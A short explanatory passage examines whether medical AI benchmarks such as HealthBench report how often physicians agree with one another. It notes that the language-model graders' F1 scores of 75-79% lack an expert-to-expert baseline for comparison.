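OpenAI compared its automatic grader with physicians for the original HealthBench. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 matched physicians' judgments about as well as physicians matched one another. OpenMFM describes the three phases for HealthBench Professional but gives no agreement figure, and OpenAI gives none for its 2026 comparison of physicians' and models' answers.

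Liu and colleagues report how many rounds of review the tasks needed, but not how often two physicians agreed. Approval of the final version doesn't measure agreement, because a task entered the test only after a physician had approved every edit.

Gong and colleagues compared a majority vote of three language models with experts' judgments on 300 cases and reported F1 scores, which combine precision and catch rate, of 75% to 79%. Readers can't tell whether 79% is close to what another expert would achieve, because that would require two experts to grade the same conversations separately. The experts did vote on which criteria to keep or delete, but Gong and colleagues give no agreement figure when describing those votes, and such a figure wouldn't show how often experts agree on whether a chatbot met the criteria.
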